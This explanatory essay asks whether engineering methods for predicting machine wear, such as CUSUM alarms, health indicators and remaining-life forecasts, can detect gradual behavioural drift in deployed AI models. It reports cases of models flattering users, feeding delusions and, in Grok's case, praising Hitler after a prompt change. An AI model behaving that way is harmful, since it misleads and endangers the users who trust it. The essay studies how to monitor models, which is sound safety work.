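# Detecting gradual drift in the behaviour of deployed AI models before it becomes failure

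## What drift in a deployed model is, and what catching it early requires

Drift is a lasting change in how a deployed AI model behaves. Before releasing a model, companies test whether it helps with crimes, deceives users or takes unauthorised actions. A model can pass these tests and, some months after release, behave worse than it did in them. The question is whether anyone could have predicted the change.

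Engineers can often detect wear in bearings and jet engines before a part breaks, because wear builds up over time and sensors pick up its traces. This discipline is called prognostics and health management. Whether its methods carry over to AI models depends on what changes in a model, how fast it changes, and whether anyone can measure the change in time to act.

A deployed model's behaviour can change without notice. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5, a benchmark called SpiralBench tested it in simulated conversations where a second model played a user sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. In early October, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, repeated fourteen of those conversations through the same endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a particular model to outside software. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery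 and feeding a delusion had outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by roughly ten to one. In October, the helpful behaviours outweighed the harmful ones by a similar ratio, although the endpoint's name had not changed. An older model, GPT-4o, scored about the same in both months, so the difference is unlikely to come from how the retest was run. This change was an improvement, but users could not have detected a change for the worse from the endpoint's name either.

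### What can change while the name stays the same

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it. The model's responses depend on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Providers sometimes replace the weights without changing the model's name, which is one reason a model that passes its tests on release day "is not necessarily the same model a month later" (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). Safety policies and serving infrastructure can also change while the endpoint stays the same, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

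Providers can also change a model's behaviour by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. Such an edit can take effect quickly without a full update of the model, the programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025). Late on July 7, 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, restored outdated instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and one not to fear offending people. The next day Grok was praising Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, xAI said, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

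A model's settings can also affect its behaviour. Many models reason at length before they answer, and operators can shorten that reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. Kaplan gave a small model further training on harmful medical advice and found that its answers looked almost normal with reasoning on and clearly worse with reasoning off. Changing this setting can therefore expose a problem that was already in the weights.

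The machines and software that run a model can also change its behaviour. In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, one corrupted output, and one came from a compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip it runs on. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), users' complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Nobody reported that these faults made the models less safe, but faults of this kind could.

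Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by operating other software, also depend on tools that other people maintain. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 tool servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. When the researchers simulated such changes, GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse at its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse, even though the models themselves had not changed.

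Many products also keep notes about each user and feed them into later conversations, and users change what they ask over time. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three open models over long conversations. It found that talk resembling therapy, or philosophical talk about AI, moved that activity away from the pattern typical of an ordinary helpful assistant. The shift happens within one conversation and doesn't carry over to a new one, so it is not drift. But if a product attracts more and more of these conversations, its average behaviour will change.

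### Different questions or different answers

In that last case, we need to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how the model responds to the same inputs, which is easy to overlook in practice. Suppose a chatbot receives ten dangerous requests a day and complies with one, but later gives five dangerous answers a day. This could be because it now receives fifty dangerous requests a day and still complies with a tenth of them, or because it still receives ten but now complies with half.

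A rise in the daily count of harmful answers can come from a change in the users or a change in the model. Both can hurt people, but they need different repairs, and only a change in the model makes the old safety tests out of date as a description of it. Putting a fixed set of questions to the system repeatedly helps tell the two apart. If the answers to those questions hold steady while the daily count climbs, the users have changed. However, the set contains only the questions somebody thought of at the start, and the new users may be asking others.

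Statisticians have long studied "concept drift", a change in the data reaching a prediction system or in the relation between those data and the right answer. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the problem is broader for language models, because the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy can all change as well. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which of these changed.

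### Why a frozen model does not wear out

A model's weights are numbers in a file, and answering a question reads the file without changing it, so the billionth answer comes from the same numbers as the first. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out how much safety testing relies on this: evaluators test a fixed model, users get the same model, and the result stays valid until the next update.

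Hours of use matter a great deal for an engine, but they predict nothing about a frozen model itself. An update is more like replacing a part than wearing one down. A long series of updates could still have an effect similar to wear if each one slightly weakened the model's safety training.

Stored memory makes a deployed model even less like a fixed object, because the memory grows with use even when the weights do not change. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had simulated users voice a mistaken belief in a short conversation, then asked the model a question on which that belief pointed to the wrong answer. They counted how often the model abandoned an answer it had got right without any context and adopted the user's mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 1.6% of the time when it was shown the conversation itself, and 40.2% of the time when it was instead given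 notes on the conversation from a commercial memory system. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and omit the correction.

Real users' histories have a similar effect. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that overly agreeable answers increased most when models received a memory profile of the user, rising 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both studies compare a model with memory to the same model without it. Neither followed one user's memory for months, so they don't show whether the flattery keeps growing as memory accumulates, though that is plausible.

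A model that keeps adjusting its weights while it serves users could wear in a way much closer to how a machine does. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that the most advanced models were not yet learning this way at scale.

### Steps and ramps

A step is a sudden, lasting change, and a ramp is a change that builds up slowly. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an invented example of a step, in which three successive versions of a model correctly tell people to call for urgent medical help 85%, 90% and then 20% of the time. Grok's collapse in July 2025 is a real example.

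Clear cases of gradual change are harder to find, but *ProbeID* (2026) reports one among connected tools. It sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers at intervals over 77 days. Seven tools began to answer differently, although every server reported the same version number throughout. The answers from one of them, a recommender for Amazon's cloud service AWS, moved further and further from the original ones. If someone had swapped the software behind the tool, its answers would have changed once and then stayed at the new level.

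A series of sudden changes can look like gradual drift. When a company rolls out an update to another tenth of its users each day, average behaviour shifts over ten days, although each user sees a sudden change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate product changes that affected different users on different schedules and together looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Extrapolating a trend caused by a rollout would predict a collapse that never comes, because the trend ends when the rollout does. Two measurements cannot show whether a change was sudden or gradual. The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found between August and October could have happened overnight or over eight weeks.

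### Where failure begins

A monitor should raise an alarm for changes in safety-relevant behaviour, but not for changes in how often a model uses bullet points. Behaviour is safety-relevant if a change in it can cause harm. Examples include complying with dangerous requests, deceiving, flattering users and exceeding an authorised task.

Even for safety-relevant behaviour, somebody has to decide how much of it counts as failure. A chatbot that flatters its users more than it did last month keeps answering, so no event marks the point of failure. The threshold for failure depends on the harm and on the number of people exposed. A rate of one answer in a hundred may be tolerable for flattery but is not for working instructions for a weapon.

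It also matters whether the threshold is relative or absolute. In the ordinary chat interface, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per turn. GPT-5 would therefore easily pass a test that compared it with GPT-4o, but might well fail one that set a fixed limit on flattery.

No standard settles these choices. Experts at workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency, asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists both baselines and thresholds as gaps in current practice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", a maximum distance from the tested state beyond which a new evaluation starts automatically. Someone would still have to choose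 that distance, and the initiative concedes that nobody has fully developed the idea.

### Noticing, judging and predicting

Catching drift early requires noticing that behaviour has changed, telling whether the change is harmful, and predicting when it will become a failure. A method that does one of these tasks well may not help with the others.

Drift is hard to notice because a model's outputs vary even when nothing has changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeatedly sent identical prompts to two models with the setting that controls randomness at zero. For GPT-4o mini, the number of differently worded answers was still 24% of the number of runs. Nicholson calls this "baseline behavioural drift", but it is random variation because it involves no lasting change. Any alarm for drift has to distinguish lasting changes from this variation.

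Kaplan asks whether a rise in a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. Suppose a team puts 1,000 questions to its model every week and normally gets about four harmful answers, though chance alone could make it two or seven. If the team sets its alarm at nine harmful answers, chance will trigger it about once a year, and the team will detect a true rise to 0.9% after about two weeks on average. Raising the threshold to thirteen nearly eliminates false alarms but delays detection to about eight weeks. To shorten the delay without adding false alarms, the team would have to ask more questions or use the results better, for instance by adding up small excesses from week to week, as the CUSUM method does. A gradual rise takes even longer to detect because the rate is barely above normal in the first weeks.

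Watching more behaviours brings more false alarms, and twenty separate counts of this kind would produce about twenty a year. Combining the counts into one overall score is not a solution, because in Kaplan's experiments such a score would have missed the drift, which was concentrated in a few behaviours.

Telling whether a change is harmful takes a different kind of evidence from detecting it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes counting the requests in a fixed set on which two successive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a person. A difference "is not itself a failure", because the new version may be choosing better, so an inspector can use the count only to decide where to look. The count also misses cases where both versions answer but the second answer has become dangerous. Even a large,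 consistent difference can be harmless. One of the seven changed tools in *ProbeID* differed as much as the scale allowed at every check, presumably because it reports current conditions, which change. When a difference is worrying, the next step may still be unclear. A participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was uncertain what the plan is once monitoring turns up an anomaly.

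Prediction has the most requirements. The change must be gradual, with enough readings along the way to show a trend, a threshold for the trend to cross, and some reason to believe that the trend will continue. Engineers with all four can estimate a machine's remaining useful life. A sudden change gives them no trend to extrapolate. No reading of Grok's behaviour on July 6, 2025, for example, could have revealed the update of July 7. Testing a new version before users get it can catch a sudden change. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies building on someone else's model do this with automatic gates that block any update falling short of set safety and performance standards. However, a company can only test an update it knows is coming, and if the provider changes the model without notice, the company finds out only from the model's answers.

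## Bearings and jet engines: how wear is tracked and failure predicted

Engineers can measure a bearing's wear as it builds up and use the measurements to time the repair. The cruder alternatives are to wait for a fault and then fix it, or to replace parts on a timetable set at the design stage. The timetable may be based on the lifetimes of earlier parts, which give a hazard rate (the chance that a part that has survived until now will fail in the next moment). But the timetable is the same for a machine that runs gently and one that runs hot all day.

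Predictive maintenance relies on readings from the individual machine. *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics* (Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou, 2025) divides the work into four stages: extracting useful features from the sensor signals, diagnosing faults, predicting the remaining life, and deciding what to do in response.

### From vibration readings to a health indicator

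An accelerometer on a bearing's housing can take thousands of readings a second. Averaging them doesn't show how strong the vibration is, because positive and negative readings cancel. Readings of 3, −3, 3 and −3 average zero, as do readings of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Engineers therefore square the readings, average the squares and take the square root. This root mean square (RMS) is 3 for the first series and 1 for the second. *Domain-Adaptive Health Indicator Learning with Degradation-Stage Synchronized Sampling and Cross-Domain Autoencoder* (Choo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses RMS because it responds strongly to gradual wear. Kurtosis, another common choice, measures how spiky the signal is, but stray spikes unrelated to wear can distort it.

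A health indicator is a number meant to track how far a machine has degraded. The best indicator may differ from the quantity users care about. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 15 telecommunications lasers. As a laser ages, it needs more current to produce the same amount of light. Measuring only the light would not reveal this ageing, so the engineers tracked the current and counted a laser as failed once its current had risen by 10%.

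An engine vibrates more at full power than when idling, so stronger vibration doesn't always mean wear. *Identifying Optimal Prognostic Parameters from Data*, by Coble and Hines, describes the usual remedy. A model of the healthy machine estimates what each sensor should read, and engineers subtract that estimate from the actual reading. The difference, called the residual, should stay near zero while the machine is healthy, whatever its load. Asking a chatbot a fixed set of questions serves roughly the same purpose, because it separates changes in the chatbot from changes in what users ask.

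### Three tests of an indicator

Engineers often have dozens of candidate indicators and need a way to choose among them. Coble and Hines give formulas for scoring each indicator on three properties that a good one should have. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and calculating the scores requires records from several machines that ran until they failed.

Monotonicity measures whether the indicator keeps moving in one direction. For a machine with n readings,

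monotonicity = |number of rises − number of falls| / (n − 1)

and the final score is the average over all the machines. A record of eleven readings with eight rises and two falls scores 0.6. The test reflects an assumption that machines do not heal, so an indicator that goes up and down is probably measuring something other than damage.

Prognosability measures whether different machines fail at about the same value of the indicator:

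prognosability = exp(−standard deviation of the values at failure / average distance from starting value to value at failure)

Suppose three bearings all start at 1. If they fail at 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2, the score is exp(−0.2/4), or 0.95. If they fail at 3, 5 and 7, it drops to 0.61, and nobody can set the failure threshold with much confidence.

Trendability measures whether the machines follow paths of the same shape. Coble and Hines take, for each machine, the share of steps on which the indicator rises and add the share on which its rise speeds up. Calling that sum t,

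trendability = 1 − standard deviation of t across the machines

They warn that this version is very sensitive to noise. MathWorks, which sells engineering software, uses a different definition: the smallest absolute correlation between the records of any two machines. Under that definition, one machine that degrades differently from the others is enough to make the score low.

In Coble and Hines's illustration, a clean set of similar curves scores 1.00 for monotonicity, 0.98 for prognosability and 1.00 for trendability. Adding measurement noise to the same curves lowers prognosability to 0.79 and trendability to 0.94. A poor indicator, with curves of different shapes that end at different heights, scores 0.50, 0.26 and 0.03 on the same three measures.

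Comparing machines is harder when they work under different conditions. Choo and colleagues point out that the same kind of signal may rise with wear on one machine and fall on another. They use change-point detection to divide each machine's record into stages of degradation, then match the stages across machines. This method and a new neural network together raised a combined score of indicator quality by 24.1% over earlier methods, on public bearing records and data from Korean defence equipment.

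### Raising the alarm

A healthy machine's readings fluctuate too. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations above the machine's normal average. It catches a big jump at once, but it doesn't use earlier readings, so a small lasting rise can go undetected for a long time.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

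Here xₜ is the latest reading, μ₀ is the normal average, and k is a small allowance that engineers subtract at each reading. The sum S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit h. While the machine is healthy, subtracting k keeps bringing the sum back down. The "max" stops the sum from going below zero. Without it, the sum could fall far below zero during a long healthy period, and a later fault would take longer to detect.

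Take a bearing with a normal vibration level of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and set k = 0.5 and h = 4. The bearing starts to vibrate more at the fifth reading.

| Reading | xₜ | xₜ − μ₀ − k | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.4 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 9.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
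| 9 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 0.9 | 4.8 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the tenth reading. The highest single reading was only 2.1 standard deviations above normal, so the simple rule would have missed the change. The sum also shows roughly when the change began. The best estimate is the reading just after the sum was last at zero (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*), which here is the fifth.

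The choice of k depends on the size of rise that matters. Half of that rise is the best value: for a given rate of false alarms, no other rule detects a rise of that size sooner on average. The limit h then sets the balance between false alarms and delay. Engineers describe false alarms by the average run length, the average number of readings between them when nothing has changed. Bourazas gives an approximation for readings in units of one standard deviation, with b standing for h + 1.166:

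average run length ≈ (exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²)

To get the average delay after a rise, one replaces k with k minus the size of the rise. The results for two limits, next to the single-reading rule, are:

| Rule | Readings between false alarms | Delay for a rise of 1 standard deviation | Delay for a rise of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading 3 standard deviations high | 741 | 44 | 161 |
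| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 338 | 8 | 27 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 938 | 10 | 38 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and delays detection of the larger rise by only two more readings. With the higher limit, CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the single-reading rule and detects the rise sooner.

These delays are for a sudden change, and a gradual one such as wear takes longer to detect. If the indicator climbs steadily by a hundredth of a standard deviation per reading, without noise, the allowance keeps the sum at zero for the first 50 readings, and the sum does not pass 4 until the 78th. Noise would usually trigger the alarm somewhat earlier.

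The formula also assumes that the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the next. On real machines it often isn't, since a warm afternoon affects every reading taken that afternoon. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to run for 200 readings between false alarms runs for only 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. The standard remedy is to model the correlation first, then apply CUSUM to the differences between the readings and the model's predictions. Other versions of the formula handle counts of events, and a monitor for rare harmful answers from an AI model would need one of these.

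An alarm shows that the indicator has risen, but doesn't identify the fault or give the time of failure. The next step is to diagnose the fault, because a machine may degrade differently under different faults. Coble and Hines recommend a separate forecasting model for each fault.

### Predicting the time of failure

Remaining useful life is the time until the indicator first reaches the failure threshold. It can also be measured in distance travelled, fuel burned or cycles completed, according to MathWorks' *Models for Predicting Remaining Useful Life*. Engineers can estimate it from how long earlier machines with similar records lasted, or by extending the indicator's trend to the threshold.

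The simplest trend is a straight line with noise around it. In the Wiener process, a standard model of this kind, the indicator rises at a steady average rate while many small random steps push it up or down. The typical total of these steps grows with the square root of time, so the unit of noise is "per square-root hour". This model is preferred to two common alternatives in *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) because the alternatives require an indicator that never falls, and real readings sometimes do.

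Suppose the indicator has 0.4 left to go before it reaches the threshold, rises by 0.02 per hour on average, and has noise of 0.05 per square-root hour. Writing d for the distance left, v for the trend and σ for the noise,

expected remaining life = d / v = 0.4 / 0.02 = 20 hours

standard deviation = √(dσ² / v³) = √(0.4 × 0.0025 / 0.000008) = √125 ≈ 11 hours

The forecast is therefore 20 hours, give or take 11. The possible failure times follow a lopsided curve called the inverse Gaussian distribution. About 10% of such machines fail within 9 hours and half within about 17, while about 6% last more than 40. A crew that can accept a 10% risk of failure must therefore replace the part within 9 hours, even though its expected life is 20.

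The noise also affects the monotonicity test. If engineers read this machine every hour, the indicator would rise between readings only 66% of the time, giving a monotonicity of about 0.31. With readings every 25 hours, it would rise 98% of the time, giving 0.95. The wear is the same in both cases, which is one reason to smooth the data before applying the test, as Coble and Hines advise.

The forecast depends heavily on the trend. If the trend is half as steep, at 0.01 per hour, the expected life doubles to 40 hours and the standard deviation nearly triples to 32. At 0.005 per hour, the expected life is 80 hours and the standard deviation is 89, so the forecast is of very little use.

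With no trend, the expected time to reach the threshold is infinite. When it reaches the threshold, the indicator has risen by exactly 0.4. The random steps contribute nothing to this rise on average, so the trend must account for all of it. With a trend of 0.02, this means 0.4 = 0.02 × expected time, which gives the 20 hours. With a trend of zero, the equation becomes 0.4 = 0 × expected time, which no finite time satisfies.

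A machine without a trend is still at risk, because random steps alone will eventually carry the indicator across the threshold. Half of such machines cross within about 141 hours, but about 6% have still not crossed after 10,000 hours, and 0.6% have not crossed after a million. These slow cases make the average crossing time infinite, so it is no use for planning a repair.

If the trend points away from the threshold, most machines never reach it. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) gives the chance of ever crossing as exp(−2dv/σ²), where v is now the speed of improvement. If the machine in the example improved by 0.02 per hour instead of getting worse, its chance of ever reaching the threshold would be about 1 in 600.

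Engineers therefore need a good estimate of the trend, which takes a long time to get from a single machine. After 25 hours of observation, the uncertainty in the estimated trend is 0.05/√25, or 0.01 per hour, which is half of the trend itself. The forecast could then reasonably be anything from 13 to 40 hours. More frequent readings would not help, because the randomness in this model is in the wear, not the sensor. Only longer observation or data from other machines can narrow the range. Coble and Hines start from the average path of earlier machines and give the new machine's own readings more weight as they come in.

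Wear may also not follow a straight line. Cracks in metal, for example, tend to grow faster as they get longer, so a line fitted to the early readings would predict failure too late. Clark and colleagues warn that the Wiener model gives biased results when its assumed trend is wrong. In most cases they recommend fitting a curve, based where possible on the physics of the damage, and treating the scatter around it as measurement error. However, when the scatter is large, this method can make the forecast look more certain than it is.

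### A recent result on jet engines

Researchers often test their forecasts on C-MAPSS, a public NASA data set of turbofan engines that run until they fail. The engines are simulated, so every failure time is known exactly. In the simplest part of the data, all engines operate under one set of conditions and have one type of fault. Researchers get the complete records of 100 engines to learn from, then predict the remaining life of 100 others from records that stop before failure.

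In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life*, Thil, Read and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on readings from healthy engines only. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. As an engine wears, its readings look less like the ones the network learned from, and the reconstruction gets worse. They measured this mismatch inside the network and used it as a health indicator. They added a second kind of indicator by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and recording how much the results varied. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the engine's remaining life from the indicators.

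Together, the indicators predicted an engine's remaining life with a root-mean-square error of 11.23 flight cycles, close to the best earlier result of 11.17. Each indicator alone had an error of between 18 and 22 cycles. An error of 11 cycles matters more for an engine with 15 cycles left than for one with 100. Root-mean-square error also gives early and late forecasts equal weight, although replacing an engine too early wastes money and replacing it too late can be dangerous.

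Scores from different studies are not always comparable, because many researchers, but not all, count any remaining life above 125 cycles as exactly 125. They do this because the simulated engines degrade slowly at first and much faster near the end, so early sensor readings show hardly any wear from which to predict a distant failure.

Thil and colleagues also found that the three standard tests predicted forecast accuracy poorly. On engines with two types of fault, the indicator with the best scores for monotonicity and prognosability, 0.82 and 0.77, gave an error of 27.6 cycles, while the one with the worst prognosability, 0.15, gave an error of only 16.4. The tests can still help narrow down the candidates, but the only reliable way to check an indicator is to use it to predict past failures and measure the error.

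That check is often unavailable outside a simulator. Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025), in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, note that industrial data are often noisy or incomplete and may contain few or no examples of faulty machines. Salinas-Camus and colleagues found that a large share of the machine-learning studies they reviewed did not report how uncertain their predictions were. A maintenance crew needs this information at least as much as the average error.

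### Five conditions

Together, the indicator, the alarm and the forecast depend on five conditions.

1. Damage accumulates and does not heal. Otherwise a rising indicator may turn round, and extending its trend predicts a failure that never comes. Coble and Hines consider the assumption sound for mechanical parts but not for batteries, which can partly recover during short periods of rest.

2. The damage leaves a measurable trace, early enough to act on. A bearing vibrates more for some time before it seizes. A part that snaps without warning leaves no such trace.

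3. Many similar units have already run to failure. Their records show the usual shape of the path and how much one unit differs from another. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, observe that forecasting methods generally work best when such records are plentiful, though their own method can also learn from fragments. When products last too long to wait for, engineers speed up the damage. Clark and colleagues describe an amplifier chip designed to work at 80°C, which engineers tested at 150, 195 and 237°C for about six months. They then used a known relation between temperature and the speed of chemical reactions to work out how long it would last at 80°C.

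4. There is a known failure threshold. Moving it changes the forecast even if the machine stays the same: in the example above, a threshold 0.2 higher adds 10 hours to the expected life. Engineers can set it by running some units to failure, or by judgment if they understand exactly what the indicator measures.

5. The damage does not affect the sensor. The curve-fitting model that Clark and colleagues recommend includes measurement error, but assumes that the error has the same spread however worn the unit is. This is reasonable for an accelerometer, which normally stays accurate while the bearing beneath it wears out. But if the extra vibration also shook the accelerometer loose, its readings might fall as the bearing got worse. CUSUM would then stay at zero, and the forecast would give the bearing a longer life.

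## A proposal to manage AI systems as ageing equipment

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes maintaining AI systems much as engineers maintain bearings and engines. Companies would track how often a system fails, work out which part is responsible, and repair it before minor faults become serious.

The proposal defines failure as any departure from expected performance, so a chatbot is "down" when its servers are offline or when it gives wrong or malicious answers. In principle, the framework therefore covers safety-relevant behaviour as well as outages.

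### Subsystems and failure modes

The framework divides an AI system into five subsystems: data, the model, computing infrastructure, code and software, and the people who build and use the system. Each can fail in its own ways. Incoming data can stop resembling the training data, a model can lose an old skill while learning a new one, servers can run out of capacity, and users can trust the answers too much. Engineers score each type of failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

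The reliability of a subsystem, R, is its chance of running without failure for a given time. For the whole system, Mishra and colleagues multiply the five reliabilities:

R(system) = R(data) × R(model) × R(computing) × R(software) × R(people)

If each of the five subsystems has a 99% chance of getting through a month, the whole system has a 95% chance. The paper notes that this assumes the subsystems fail independently. An update that changes both the model and the software could break both at once, and multiplying their probabilities would then give the wrong result.

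Engineers usually summarise the reliability of repairable systems by the mean time between failures. Mishra and colleagues adapt this measure to data, defining a "mean time to data drift" as the average time until incoming data differ significantly from the training data. Suppose a bank has run three fraud-detection models, and their data drifted after 5, 7 and 12 months. The mean is 8 months, but retraining every 8 months would have been too late for two of the three.

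They also suggest accelerated testing, which engineers use when they heat a chip to age it faster. For an AI model, the stress could be noisy data or adversarial inputs, meaning inputs designed to make the model fail. They assume that the failure rate λ grows exponentially with the stress S:

λ(S) = λ₀ × exp(γS)

Here λ₀ is the failure rate in normal use, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to stress. Suppose a model fails 4 times a day at stress level 2 and 8 times a day at level 3. Each extra level doubles the rate, so the formula gives 1 failure a day at level 0, which is normal use. But a straight line through the same two points would predict no failures in normal use. Engineers can use chemistry to choose the right curve for a chip, but there is no comparable law for adversarial inputs, and it isn't clear what one "level" of them would be.

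### Repairs that leave a system "better than new"

A replacement bearing is normally no better than the original. Mishra and colleagues call AI systems "better than new" repairable systems, because developers intend each version to outperform the one before. They also allow for repairs that fail, listing possible outcomes that range from "better than new" to "worse than old".

One update can have both outcomes, depending on the behaviour. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, discusses evidence that updates meant to improve some of GPT-4's abilities can make it worse at others. Similarly, an update could leave a model better than new at programming and worse than old at refusing dangerous requests.

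Frequent repairs also make forecasting harder. If a provider replaces its model every two months, readings taken before the latest update describe a different model, and their trend may not continue.

Mishra and colleagues describe the life of an AI system with the "bathtub curve" that engineers use for machines. A machine's failure rate starts high because of design and manufacturing faults, stays low for most of its life, and rises again as parts wear out. Their example of an early failure is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages shortly after its launch in 2016. Their example from the middle period is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Their example of wear-out is recommendation systems that learn from users' clicks and show them an ever narrower range of content.

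These examples are individual failures, so they don't show how failure rates change over time. Tay's collapse doesn't show that chatbots become more reliable after launch, and a single crash can't show that a failure rate is constant. Updates also complicate the curve because each one can introduce new early faults. *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that makes the same proposal, therefore predicts several partly overlapping bathtub curves.

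### What the OpenAI case study measured

Mishra and colleagues tried out the framework on incidents that OpenAI listed on its public status page between May 1 and October 21, 2024. They sorted about 90 of them: 42 under code and software, 23 under computing, 14 under the model, 7 under data and 4 under people.

Within code and software, ChatGPT failed 17 times in 173 days, or about once every 10 days. The login system failed about once every 22 days. Surges in demand caused seven of ChatGPT's failures, more than any other cause. Other causes included a browser problem and too many captchas, the puzzles that check whether a user is human.

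The study therefore measured outages and service errors, not behaviour. Even the incidents listed under "model" mostly concerned a tool for outside developers and features for images and speech. If ChatGPT had started helping with dangerous requests, the status page could still have shown every service working all summer.

ChatGPT's failure rate began high and then levelled off. Mishra and colleagues label this pattern "infant mortality" followed by random failures, though they call the labels "purely suggestive". ChatGPT was already about 18 months old when the data began, so the early peak did not come at the start of its life. The peak could reflect OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, but 17 incidents are too few to tell.

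Much larger records of outages now exist. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers from 2025 and 2026. For the 17 providers that develop large general-purpose models, Wu removed duplicates from 5,291 status reports, which left 3,085 separate incidents. Of these, 709 were disruptions that mattered to developers and lasted between an hour and a day. Counting only those 709, rather than every report, makes the mean time between failures for the same services more than seven times as long.

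Companies' internal records have a similar focus. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the software that runs the model.

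Mishra and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, for data on harm caused by AI systems. The average gap between incidents fell from 3,164 days in 1992 to 2 days in 2024. They acknowledge that more thorough reporting may explain part of the fall. There were also far more AI systems in 2024, so each one could have become safer while the gap shrank. Measuring a failure rate requires knowing how many systems were in use, which the database doesn't record.

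### When age predicts failure

The hazard rate, or a survivor's chance of failing in the next moment, shows whether a system ages. At age t it is:

h(t) = f(t) / R(t)

Here f(t) is the rate at which members of the original group fail at age t, and R(t) is the share still working at that age. Suppose a company starts with 100 machines, has 20 still working after 200 days, and loses 2 of them the next day. That day, 2% of the original group failed, but the hazard was 2 in 20, or 10%.

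Mishra and colleagues recommend the Weibull distribution for hazards that change with age:

h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β − 1)

The number η sets the timescale: about 63% of the group has failed by age η. The number β determines whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises. With η set at 100 days, the chance that a working machine fails in the next 10 days is:

| Age now | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
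|---|---|---|---|
| New | 27% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 50 days | 6.5% | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 100 days | 4.8% | 9.5% | 28% |

Scheduled replacement reduces failures only if the hazard rises with age. When β is 1, a machine that has run for 100 days is exactly as likely to fail as a new one, so replacing it on a schedule wastes money. When β is below 1, replacing a 100-day-old machine with a new one raises the risk of failure from 4.8% to 27%.

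The mean time between failures can be the same in all these cases. ChatGPT's average would be 10 days whether its 17 failures were spread evenly, came mostly in May or came mostly in October.

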